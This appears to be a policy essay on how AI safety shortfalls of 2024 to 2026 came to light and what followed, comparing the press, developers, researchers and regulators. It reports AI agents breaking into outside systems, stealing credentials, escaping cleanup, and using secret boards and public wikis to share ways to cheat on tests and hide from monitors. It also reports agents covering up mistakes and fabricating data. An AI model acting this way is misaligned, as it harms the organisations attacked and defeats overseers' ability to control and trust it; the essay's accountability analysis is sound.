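| By October 2026 | OpenAI | Staff warnings about monitoring not acted on | Press (New York Times) | More than 3 months |

Counting by channel gives this result.

| Who spoke first | 2024–25 | 2026 | Total |
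|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Developer | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside researchers and watchdog groups | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside evaluator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Injured company | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 11 | 19 |

The press made the most first disclosures over the whole period, but only because of the first two years. In 2026 developers made twice as many as reporters did.

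The perfect score for 2024–25 is partly due to how one finds old cases. People mention a successful investigation for years, but few remember a fault that a developer admitted in the middle of a long technical report. A search that started from system cards or user complaints would probably find cases from those years in which the press was not first.

Three of the 2026 entries can also be disputed. OpenAI denies that it had to apply the extra safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, and it does not regard its agents' conduct on US government websites as a breach. The British evaluator's own choices helped cause the incident it reported. Without those three, and with the German wiki credited to Reuters, the press and the developers would each have three of the remaining eight. That would still be a large change from eight out of eight.

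### Decisions and break-ins

The change seems mainly due to a different kind of shortfall coming to light. Nine of the nineteen cases are about company decisions, such as how long to test a model or what to put in a contract, and the press was first in eight of them. The other ten are about what a model did, and the press was first in only two, Meta's chatbots and Gemini's break-ins.

A decision to shorten a test normally leaves evidence only inside the company, so somebody has to leak it for the public to find out. When a model breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim also has evidence, and if the model writes on a public website, anyone may see it. In 2026 AI agents became capable enough to leave a lot of evidence outside the company.

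OpenAI is the only developer involved in twelve of the cases and shares another with Anthropic. This may reflect its conduct, but OpenAI also has many former employees willing to talk, a long public record of safety promises and a lawsuit that put its leaders under oath.

The table doesn't include xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, or any Chinese developer. Their absence isn't evidence that they are safer. None of them was among the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, and a developer that promises little has less to fall short of. Reporters working in English also have fewer sources in Chinese companies.

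The inventory is probably missing some episodes that nobody has exposed. Nolan reported that by early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. If even a tenth of those alerts each concerned a separate, serious episode, there would be ten more cases to add.

### How the Hugging Face attack came out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, days after the attack. An intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run its code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face studied more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole operation.

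Hugging Face found evidence of the breach in its own logs and did not need a leak to learn of it. But the logs did not show who was responsible, and the company wrote that it did not know which model the attacker had used. Press coverage followed the company's post, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, relied on that post.

The next day OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing their cyber abilities. It said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference in August that staff had not realised the models had broken out for a second time until Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's staff found the activity in their own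 records after the announcement. In that case, Hugging Face alerted OpenAI as well as the public.

At the conference, OpenAI also revealed facts it had left out of its July post. Its models had been swapping notes on a secret message board through May and June. Staff had noticed an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the models got out again two days later. OpenAI then published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The public had to wait five weeks after OpenAI's first admission for that account, even though the company was cooperating with the victim and had promised a report.

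### Anthropic's three break-ins

Outsiders might never have learned of the break-ins by Anthropic's models if the company had not disclosed them on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's admission. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six test runs. It tried to contact the three organisations affected, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

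In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning identified the system as real, but the model continued.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

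A developer that discloses its own failure also gets to interpret it first. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. It also listed how its case differed from OpenAI's, and most of the differences favoured Anthropic. A reporter with the same facts might well have begun with the model that knew it was attacking a real company and continued the attack.

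But Anthropic itself published that fact, along with enough detail for readers to disagree with its interpretation. It also promised to release a redacted transcript of the PyPI attack and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. Few anonymous accounts in the press have given readers as much to check.

### An evaluator's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a failure in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven AI models at a cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted nineteen unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, across ten of the attempts. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) dates the report to 4 August, a week after AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

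In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone had suffered real harm.

Mythos 5 took seventeen of the nineteen actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs influenced one another. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, allowed internet access and, in some runs, given instructions that made the task look impossible when it wasn't.

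AISI acknowledged these mistakes and said it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved. The case belongs in the inventory because the models attacked people without being told to, but AISI shares the blame with the developers. AISI also published the findings within a week, although they embarrassed it.

### The Medicare portal

SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported an announcement by Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 24 September. He said an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. Investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

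Documents later tabled in the Australian parliament show the timeline, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for security tips from the public.

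So 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the break-in, at least another 29 before it told the agency, and 14 more before the public heard. OpenAI attributed the wait between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The government was responsible for the last two weeks. Services Australia did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only after nine days. Messages between officials show they worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A government, like a company, can therefore have an interest in controlling an announcement. The public learned about these delays because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and a minister released them.

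For four of the 2026 cases, we know both when the responsible organisation learned of the problem and when the public did. Anthropic published six days after finding its incidents, and AISI published after seven. Google had known about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks, and OpenAI had known about the Medicare portal for at least six, when someone else told the public. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but a company that waits that long clearly risks someone else announcing the problem first.

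### Researchers on the open web

In late August 2026, four researchers searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found it on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there, sharing ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, named the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

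This is the hardest case to classify because the group gave its report exclusively to Reuters. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) described the researchers' findings and also cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and had kept it quiet. The researchers were the first to disclose what the agents had done, but they could not have proved from the wiki what OpenAI had known, and the reporters disclosed that first.

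The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About half had given themselves names that suggested the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity also stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site.

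OpenAI told Reuters before publication that it could not respond properly because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share the report. This was a fair complaint. The company confirmed the episode only after the story appeared. It said the wiki case resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

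Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites where the agents had gathered. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that the Nightingale group had identified at least twelve more. Andrew Yoon of the California non-profit CivAI told Reuters that he had counted eighteen previously undisclosed sites. The two lists may overlap, so adding them together could count some sites twice. Yoon thought it "almost certain" that there was more to find.

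These searches took few resources and required no help from anyone inside OpenAI. But they work only when agents leave messages that the public can read. The same researchers could not have found the Medicare break-in, because the evidence was on a government server.

### Why developers spoke

Developers made four first disclosures in 2026 and seem to have become much more willing to report their own failures. The order of events suggests that outside pressure was a major reason. Hugging Face's post led to OpenAI's admission, which Anthropic says prompted it to search its own records.

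Twelve days after the wiki story, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had acted without permission, for example by covering up mistakes, making up data or putting files on the open internet. It said it would now investigate and report such behaviour. Within two days of Albanese's statement, it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Mother Jones reported.

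Timing alone does not prove that OpenAI would otherwise have stayed silent. After the wiki story, it had said it was developing a framework for reporting such incidents and would publish it within weeks, so the September disclosures may have been the framework's first results. Reviewing billions of runs also takes time. But a company has a stronger reason to announce an incident if it expects researchers, victims or reporters to find it, and counting who disclosed each incident first does not capture their influence.

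### Reading what companies publish

Some shortfalls are visible from what companies publish or fail to publish. The simplest example is Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which its White House pledge covered. Reporters helped by asking Google for an explanation, but they did not need a leak to see that the card was late.

When a model card is missing, the public lacks the test results, but the developer may still have run the tests. The company can fix the omission in a day by publishing the card, and readers then have to judge whether it is any good. A late card is still a loss, because people use the model for weeks without an account of its risks.

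The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was also based on a public document, OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI defended itself by saying the model had not shown it could work independently for long periods. Nolan reported that in July the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models that attacked Hugging Face plainly could, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved different models, so it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI cannot use the same defence for the models that were involved.

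"The OpenAI Files" is a much larger project based on public material. The Midas Project and another watchdog group, the Tech Oversight Project, published it in June 2025 as a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and culture. It draws on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports. Much of the information had already appeared in the media, according to Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*.

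For this reason the collection adds no first disclosures. An allegation that appears in both a newspaper and the Files is usually a single piece of evidence. The collection is more useful for seeing patterns, because it brings together complaints that different outlets published years apart. It also shows how much one kind of watchdog depends on the press, because without the earlier reporting there would have been far less to compile.

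### Could official reporting replace leaks?

The public has so far learned little from laws that require companies to report incidents, so these laws have not made leaks unnecessary. California exempts the incident reports it receives under SB 53 from its public records law. Johnston told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events", referring to cases like the German wiki. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

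The European Union's rules are stricter. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the German wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

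Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had learned of the wiki on 10 August and had 15 days to report it. A report filed on time would have reached the Commission by 25 August, ten days before the Reuters story. The Commission could have begun asking questions, but the public would still have had to wait for the researchers and Reuters. A reporting duty replaces a leak only if the regulator publishes the report or at least a summary.

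Secrecy has some justification here. An incident report may describe an unfixed security flaw, and a company will probably write more frankly to a regulator than to the public. These are good reasons to delay publication for a few weeks or remove technical details, but much weaker reasons to hide that an incident occurred.

Incident reports would also leave out most of what the press found in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's exit agreements were not an incident, and neither was its failure to give a research team the computing power it had promised. To find such problems, a regulator would need a reason to ask for contracts, budgets and test schedules, and the power to demand them.

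### What evaluators may see

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's offices could find some of these things. Anthropic's arrangement with METR covers the company's hardware, offices and internal systems, but not the architecture of its models, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

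The exception for architecture matters because if Anthropic adopted a design like the one that made GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor, its own rules would bar employees from describing it to METR. METR might still notice the effect by testing the model, but it would have trouble identifying the cause and could need a leak as much as a reporter does.

OpenAI set tighter limits on the review of the Hugging Face attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood had six days at the company. Their review covered roughly the week of the attack and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the review, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

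Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, pointed to a more lasting problem. He said METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", so it has to consider how hard it can press without losing that access. A newspaper that already gets little information from a company has less to lose by pressing it.

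Even so, the review produced one of the most influential accounts of the year. The Journal wrote that METR's report laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic days later, called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Three people with limited access but the right records were able to describe how hundreds of agents had cooperated, which a reporter relying on interviews would have struggled to do.

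Evaluators are therefore better placed than reporters to explain what a model did. They are less likely to expose what executives decided, because executives control evaluators' access and can remove passages from their findings. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to let evaluators publish without company approval, except for a short list of technical secrets that a third party checks.

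### A comparison with corporate fraud

Economists have asked the same question about fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined fraud cases at large American companies to find out who had exposed them. No single group had exposed most of them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to watch companies, did less than one might expect.

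The AI cases of 2026 are closer to this pattern than those of 2024–25. Six kinds of discloser exposed them, and none was responsible for a majority. The press had little competition in the earlier years. Banks and drug companies have auditors and a regulator entitled to see their records, but in 2024 no comparable body was checking American AI developers' safety claims.

The comparison also depends on who gets credit for a story. At least seven of the ten stories credited to the press relied partly on employees, contractors or leaked documents. Crediting the person who supplied the original information, instead of the outlet that published it, would make insiders the main source in 2024–25 and the press their main outlet. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different remedies. A shortage of reporting calls for more money and time for newsrooms, while a shortage of willing insiders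 calls for legal changes that make speaking out less risky.

Dyck and his co-authors found that money affects whether employees expose fraud. They did so more often in industries such as health care, where a law lets them claim a share of what the government recovers. The double back pay in the federal whistleblower bill would compensate people who suffered retaliation for speaking up, but it would not reward anyone for coming forward.

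## What happens after publication, and where does accountability by press stop?

A story about a safety shortfall leads to a correction only if someone with power over the developer acts on it. Most often, that is the developer's own management.

The process starts before publication, when the reporter asks the company for comment, giving managers a few days to decide whether to defend the practice or drop it. After publication, other outlets repeat the story. The Washington Post published its account of GPT-4o's hurried tests on 12 July 2024, and the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) followed soon after noon that day. The Examiner brought the story to more readers but added no evidence, since it relied on the Post's interviews.

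Employees, customers, investors or officials can then put pressure on the company. OpenAI's executives, for instance, had to answer staff questions about the exit contracts on the day of Vox's second story. After that, the company may change its practice, or an authority may open an inquiry or impose a penalty, but often nothing happens.

### Did the story cause the change?

The order of events is weak evidence that a story caused what followed it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time on 24 November 2026, the day Axios reported that AI company employees feared their own unreleased models. Investors may have been reacting to Axios, but shares fall for many reasons, and this drop came in premarket trading.

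The claim that a story caused a change is more convincing if the person who made the change names the story as the reason, or if the company was still defending the practice when the reporter called. It is less convincing if the change was already under way, or if similar practices that received no coverage changed too.

Vox's story about OpenAI does well on these tests. OpenAI was still giving people the old terms that spring, and it dropped them five days after the first article. The case is a little less clear because Jason Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. Without the story, OpenAI might still have fixed the contracts eventually, but Vox's reporting very probably determined when it did so and led it to apologise publicly.

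Meta removed its rules permitting romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them but before the article appeared. Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "did not revise them until the Reuters report made them public". This is slightly wrong and understates the reporter's influence, since the prospect of publication was enough to prompt the change.

The Axios story changed little in Senator Bernie Sanders's position. He responded by repeating his call for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Common Dreams had reported in early October that he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill for such a pause in September.

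### Ten stories and their consequences

The second column of the table below gives the time from publication to the company's first known change. A binding result is one that a court or regulator can enforce.

| Investigation | Time to the company's first change | Official follow-up | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, OpenAI's exit agreements (May 2024) | 5 days | Senator Grassley's office cites such terms in support of a whistleblower bill | None imposed; OpenAI released most former staff in writing |
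| Fortune, OpenAI's computing pledge (May 2024) | No known change | Letter from five senators after two months | None known |
| Washington Post, GPT-4o tests (July 2024) | Promise of more time, in the story itself | White House restated its expectations | None known |
| Financial Times, shorter tests at OpenAI (April 2025) | No known change | None known | None known |
| Wall Street Journal, Meta's chatbots (April 2025) | Before publication | Letter from South Carolina's attorney general in May | None known |
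| Reuters, Meta's chatbot rules (August 2025) | Before publication | Two senators' demands for documents; possibly a federal study | None traced to the story |
| The Information, Astra's technique (September 2026) | No known change to the model | Letter from Senator Blumenthal's office after 8 days | None known |
| Wall Street Journal, Gemini's break-ins (September 2026) | Google confirmed them the same day; no other known change | None known | None known |
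| Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's dismissed researchers (October 2026) | No known change | Letter from 20 House Democrats after four weeks | None known |
| Axios, unreleased models (November 2026) | No known change | Senators' calls for examiners or a pause within two days | None known |

Three of the ten stories led to a definite change in practice, each within a week of publication or before it. Officials responded to most of the ten, usually with a letter. No court or regulator is known to have imposed anything binding on a developer because of any of the stories.

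### What officials did

The White House was the natural body to respond to the Post's story, since OpenAI had promised it rigorous testing. A spokeswoman, Robyn Patterson, told the Post that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency. In the statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, she did not say whether a week of testing met them. The administration had no law to enforce the pledges, so even if it had firmly believed that OpenAI had broken one, it could have done little except complain.

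Reuters' story about Meta drew a stronger response. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. According to PolitiBrawl's *Hawley launches investigation into Meta for "sensual" AI conversations with minors*, he told Meta to preserve its records and gave it until 19 September to hand over successive versions of the policy, incident reports and its communications with regulators.

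Markey, a Democrat, wrote to Meta on 8 September to ask for a copy of the rulebook, an explanation of how Meta approved its examples, and a commitment to keep under-18s away from its chatbots. The question about approval was a good one, because Meta's claim that its senior policy staff never meant to authorise the passages depends on the answer. But a company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter. Markey had made the same request about minors in 2023, and he complained that Meta had disregarded both that request and his question about whether it had studied how chatbots affect young users.

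The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can require companies to answer its questions. Four weeks after Reuters' story, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions (FTC, 2025). The agency wanted to know how the companies had tested the chatbots' safety, how they limited children's use, and what they told parents, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

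The timing and subject suggest that Reuters' story contributed to the FTC's orders, but there are other plausible causes. Five of the seven recipients had no connection with Meta's rulebook. One of them, Character Technologies, already faced a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to its chatbot. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", so the companies had to answer, but the study itself could not end in a fine. In April 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

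State legislators were busier, with nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). It is impossible to say how many of these legislators had Reuters' story in mind, because lawsuits and other reporting had drawn attention to the same danger. A shocking story can also persuade legislators to act without helping them choose a remedy that works. Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans.

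The largest penalty Meta has faced over children probably had little to do with the chatbot story. In August 2026 it reached a settlement with state attorneys general and a separate agreement with Texas, which together require changes to Facebook and Instagram and could cost the company about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). Forty-eight states joined the main settlement, and about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting some of the same changes and paying similar sums (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms*, 2026). The dispute was about the design of social networks, but it shows that states can impose binding terms on a technology company when they have a legal claim.

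*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports three senators' responses to Axios in November 2026. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now", Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to step up. None of them announced an inquiry in the statements that Mills quoted. As Democrats, they were in the minority party, which cannot schedule hearings or issue subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for evidence) by itself. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers in 2027, which will make it easier to judge whether the senators meant what they said.

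### Inquiries that began with an incident

Several other inquiries followed incidents that companies had disclosed themselves. They are not consequences of investigative reporting, but they are useful for comparison.

On 10 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged break-ins by their models, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked both companies for the logs. Both replied without releasing them. Casar called the replies insufficient in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) and set a new deadline of 15 September. He complained in particular that Anthropic had not told him how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment. Reporters did at least obtain a number later that month, when Axios published a very rough estimate of tens of thousands of incidents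 across several organisations.

Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He asked 16 questions and called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawsuits have also prompted investigations. Several states investigated Character Technologies after the boy's family sued. Forty attorneys general later filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case about the safety and privacy problems any sale would have to address, according to National Law Review's *Coalition of 40 State AGs File Notice in Character.AI Bankruptcy Case*.

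The House Democrats' letter of 29 October had both kinds of trigger. Casar had promised "a demand for transparency" in response to the Journal's report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. His letter also covered the Hugging Face attack and the staff warnings that the New York Times had revealed. Constantin reports that it contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, and a request that OpenAI keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight existed. The link to the press is unusually clear because Casar announced the letter in response to one article and used another to show what OpenAI had left out of its previous reply.

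Congress made little more progress when companies had admitted incidents than when reporters had uncovered them. In both cases, members sent letters and the companies decided how much to reveal. This suggests that the lack of binding results is due more to the weak powers officials used than to weak reporting.

### Why some stories brought quick change

One explanation is that a company acts quickly when a document proves the practice, readers can identify the people it harms, and the company loses little by stopping. OpenAI's exit terms fit this well. Vox had the contracts, the victims were former employees with money at stake, and OpenAI could drop the threat without paying anyone. The Post's story on GPT-4o met none of these conditions. It relied on testimony, nobody could identify anyone the short tests had harmed, and longer tests would have delayed launches. A company representative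 admitted to the Post that the schedule was "just not the best way to do it", but the story led only to a promise.

This explanation does not fit Meta's case well. In April 2025 the Journal had test conversations and staff accounts but no published rulebook, yet Meta changed its assistant before the story appeared. So reporters do not need a document if the company can check their claim on its own product.

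Meta's rulebook is an even better test because Reuters exposed several rules at once. Meta deleted the passages on romance with children but kept those that let bots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since Meta could have deleted any of these rules in minutes. Having an identifiable victim doesn't explain it either. Reuters had named Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a chatbot, yet Meta would not explain why its bots could claim to be real people.

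Nobody at Meta was willing to defend the deleted passages publicly, unlike the others. Altman likewise called OpenAI's exit terms embarrassing. When a company has a respectable argument for a practice, such as OpenAI's claim that automation shortens tests, it tends to keep the practice and defend it.

Cost still affects how companies respond to exposure. OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the promised computing power was hard to defend, but those chips could earn money elsewhere, and the company is not known to have reassigned any. Reuters' later stories on scam advertising at Meta drew on internal documents, and the victims had lost money. But Meta had projected that such advertisements would bring in about a tenth of its revenue, which gave it a strong reason not to remove them all quickly. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley responded by asking for a federal investigation (Sen. Richard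 Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Call for Federal Investigation of Meta's Profiting from Scams*, 2025).

OpenAI's expensive training pauses in 2026 followed break-ins by its own models. So a company will accept a large cost for safety, but it seems to need a more serious reason than a critical article.

Companies are most likely to change a practice quickly if it is both indefensible and easy to stop. Ten stories are too few to confirm this, and it is easy to invent an explanation that fits known outcomes. A better test will be whether this explanation predicts what companies do after the next few stories.

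### Research on newspapers and corporate misconduct

Economists have tested the effect of the press on companies more rigorously by studying what happens when newspapers close. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) examined the closure of 33 American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. The closures affected 49 counties, which contained 1,357 of the facilities in the sample, such as factories and stores. The data covered 26,450 violations of federal rules by publicly traded companies, more than half of them involving workplace safety.

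Heese and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. If penalties rise by 20% at facilities whose local paper closed and by 5% at similar facilities elsewhere, the estimated effect of the closure is the extra 15 percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They compared the three years before each closure with the three years after it and found that violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

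A declining local economy might force a newspaper to close and also tempt companies to cut corners. But the effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper and among large or heavily covered companies, as one would expect if the loss of reporting were responsible. The researchers also found that violations rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away newspapers' classified advertising but gave factories no obvious reason to break safety rules.

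The two percentages are less different than they appear. The average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, so most had none in most years. The researchers therefore added one to each count and dollar amount before taking logarithms. On this scale, going from no violations to one with a typical $15,000 penalty raises a facility's violation measure by about 0.7 and its penalty measure by about 9.6. Both results could come solely from about 1.6 more facilities in every hundred having such a violation each year, an increase of about a tenth on the average of 16 violations per hundred facilities. Heese and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that violations became more serious, which may be true but isn't needed to explain the numbers.

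The study covers only violations that the authorities detected. If a closure also made detection less likely, the true increase was larger. But companies may have moved some misconduct to places without a newspaper, in which case the overall increase was smaller than the local one.

Earlier research gave mixed results, as Heese and colleagues acknowledge. In 2008, Dyck and his co-authors found that Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press, while Core and his co-authors found that companies did not change executives' pay after critical coverage.

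The newspaper study supports the idea that companies behave better when they expect someone to report on them. It suggests that the press may have prevented some AI safety shortfalls, which a list of published stories would not show. The finding about heavily covered companies is also encouraging, since few companies receive more coverage than OpenAI or Meta.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. The facilities in the study were subject to laws, inspectors and fines, so a newspaper could alert an agency that could punish them. The Rocky Mountain News in Denver exposed fraud at the telephone company Qwest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission took action the following year. A reporter who shows that an AI developer has broken a voluntary pledge often has no such agency to alert. Newspaper closures also mattered mainly in counties with a single paper, so losing one of the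 dozens of outlets that cover AI would probably matter much less.

### Where press pressure stops

Reporters cannot compel evidence, so they depend on what sources will hand over, and a company can decline to comment. Members of Congress face the same problem when they only send letters, as Casar's experience with the logs shows. But reporters can tell people with legal powers what to ask for. Markey could request Meta's rulebook by its title because Reuters had published it. If a committee subpoenaed OpenAI's testing records in 2027, it would know from the press which staff warnings to look for.

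Stories also tend to appear after the public is already using the product. Reuters described rules that Meta had used to train its chatbots, and the Post's account of GPT-4o's tests came two months after the launch. A late story can still influence the next launch, as OpenAI's promise of more testing time was meant to do. Reporters sometimes publish before a release. The Financial Times ran its story on shorter tests just before o3 came out, and Axios wrote about models that were not for sale. But OpenAI released o3 anyway, and an early warning helps only if the company or an authority is willing to delay the release.

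A third weakness is that reporters usually can't tell whether a remedy has lasted. After the Journal's tests in April 2025, Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* quoted Meta as saying it had taken "additional measures" to make its bots harder to manipulate. Four months later, Reuters found that Meta's written rules still permitted romance with children. Meta kept its revised rules private.

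Reporters can retest a public product, as the Journal did just before publication, but they can't retest internal systems. In October 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face attack and that they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours early. This is promising, but outsiders can't repeat the test, and an attack one has already studied is easier to catch than a new one. A regulator or an evaluator with continuing access would be a better judge of internal systems than a newspaper. With a settlement like Meta's with the states, a court can also enforce the terms years after reporters have moved on.

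The last problem is that companies may respond to exposure by writing less down. Vox and Reuters got results partly because OpenAI and Meta had put their worst rules in writing. Executives who have read those stories may prefer to settle awkward questions by phone. Companies may also make staff more careful about what they share, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers warned in the letter covered by Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

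Nobody has measured whether AI companies now keep fewer records, but they can't do without them entirely. Meta wrote more than 200 pages of rules because employees and contractors had to judge chatbot replies consistently, and it could not have taught them hundreds of examples by word of mouth. After Hawley told Meta to preserve its records, deleting them would also have carried legal risks. A company can more easily avoid recording why it chose a launch date or refused a request for chips. Future leaks may therefore still reveal what the rules were, but less about who wanted them and why. Laws that require developers to keep records of their safety decisions would help, provided someone outside the company has the right to read them.
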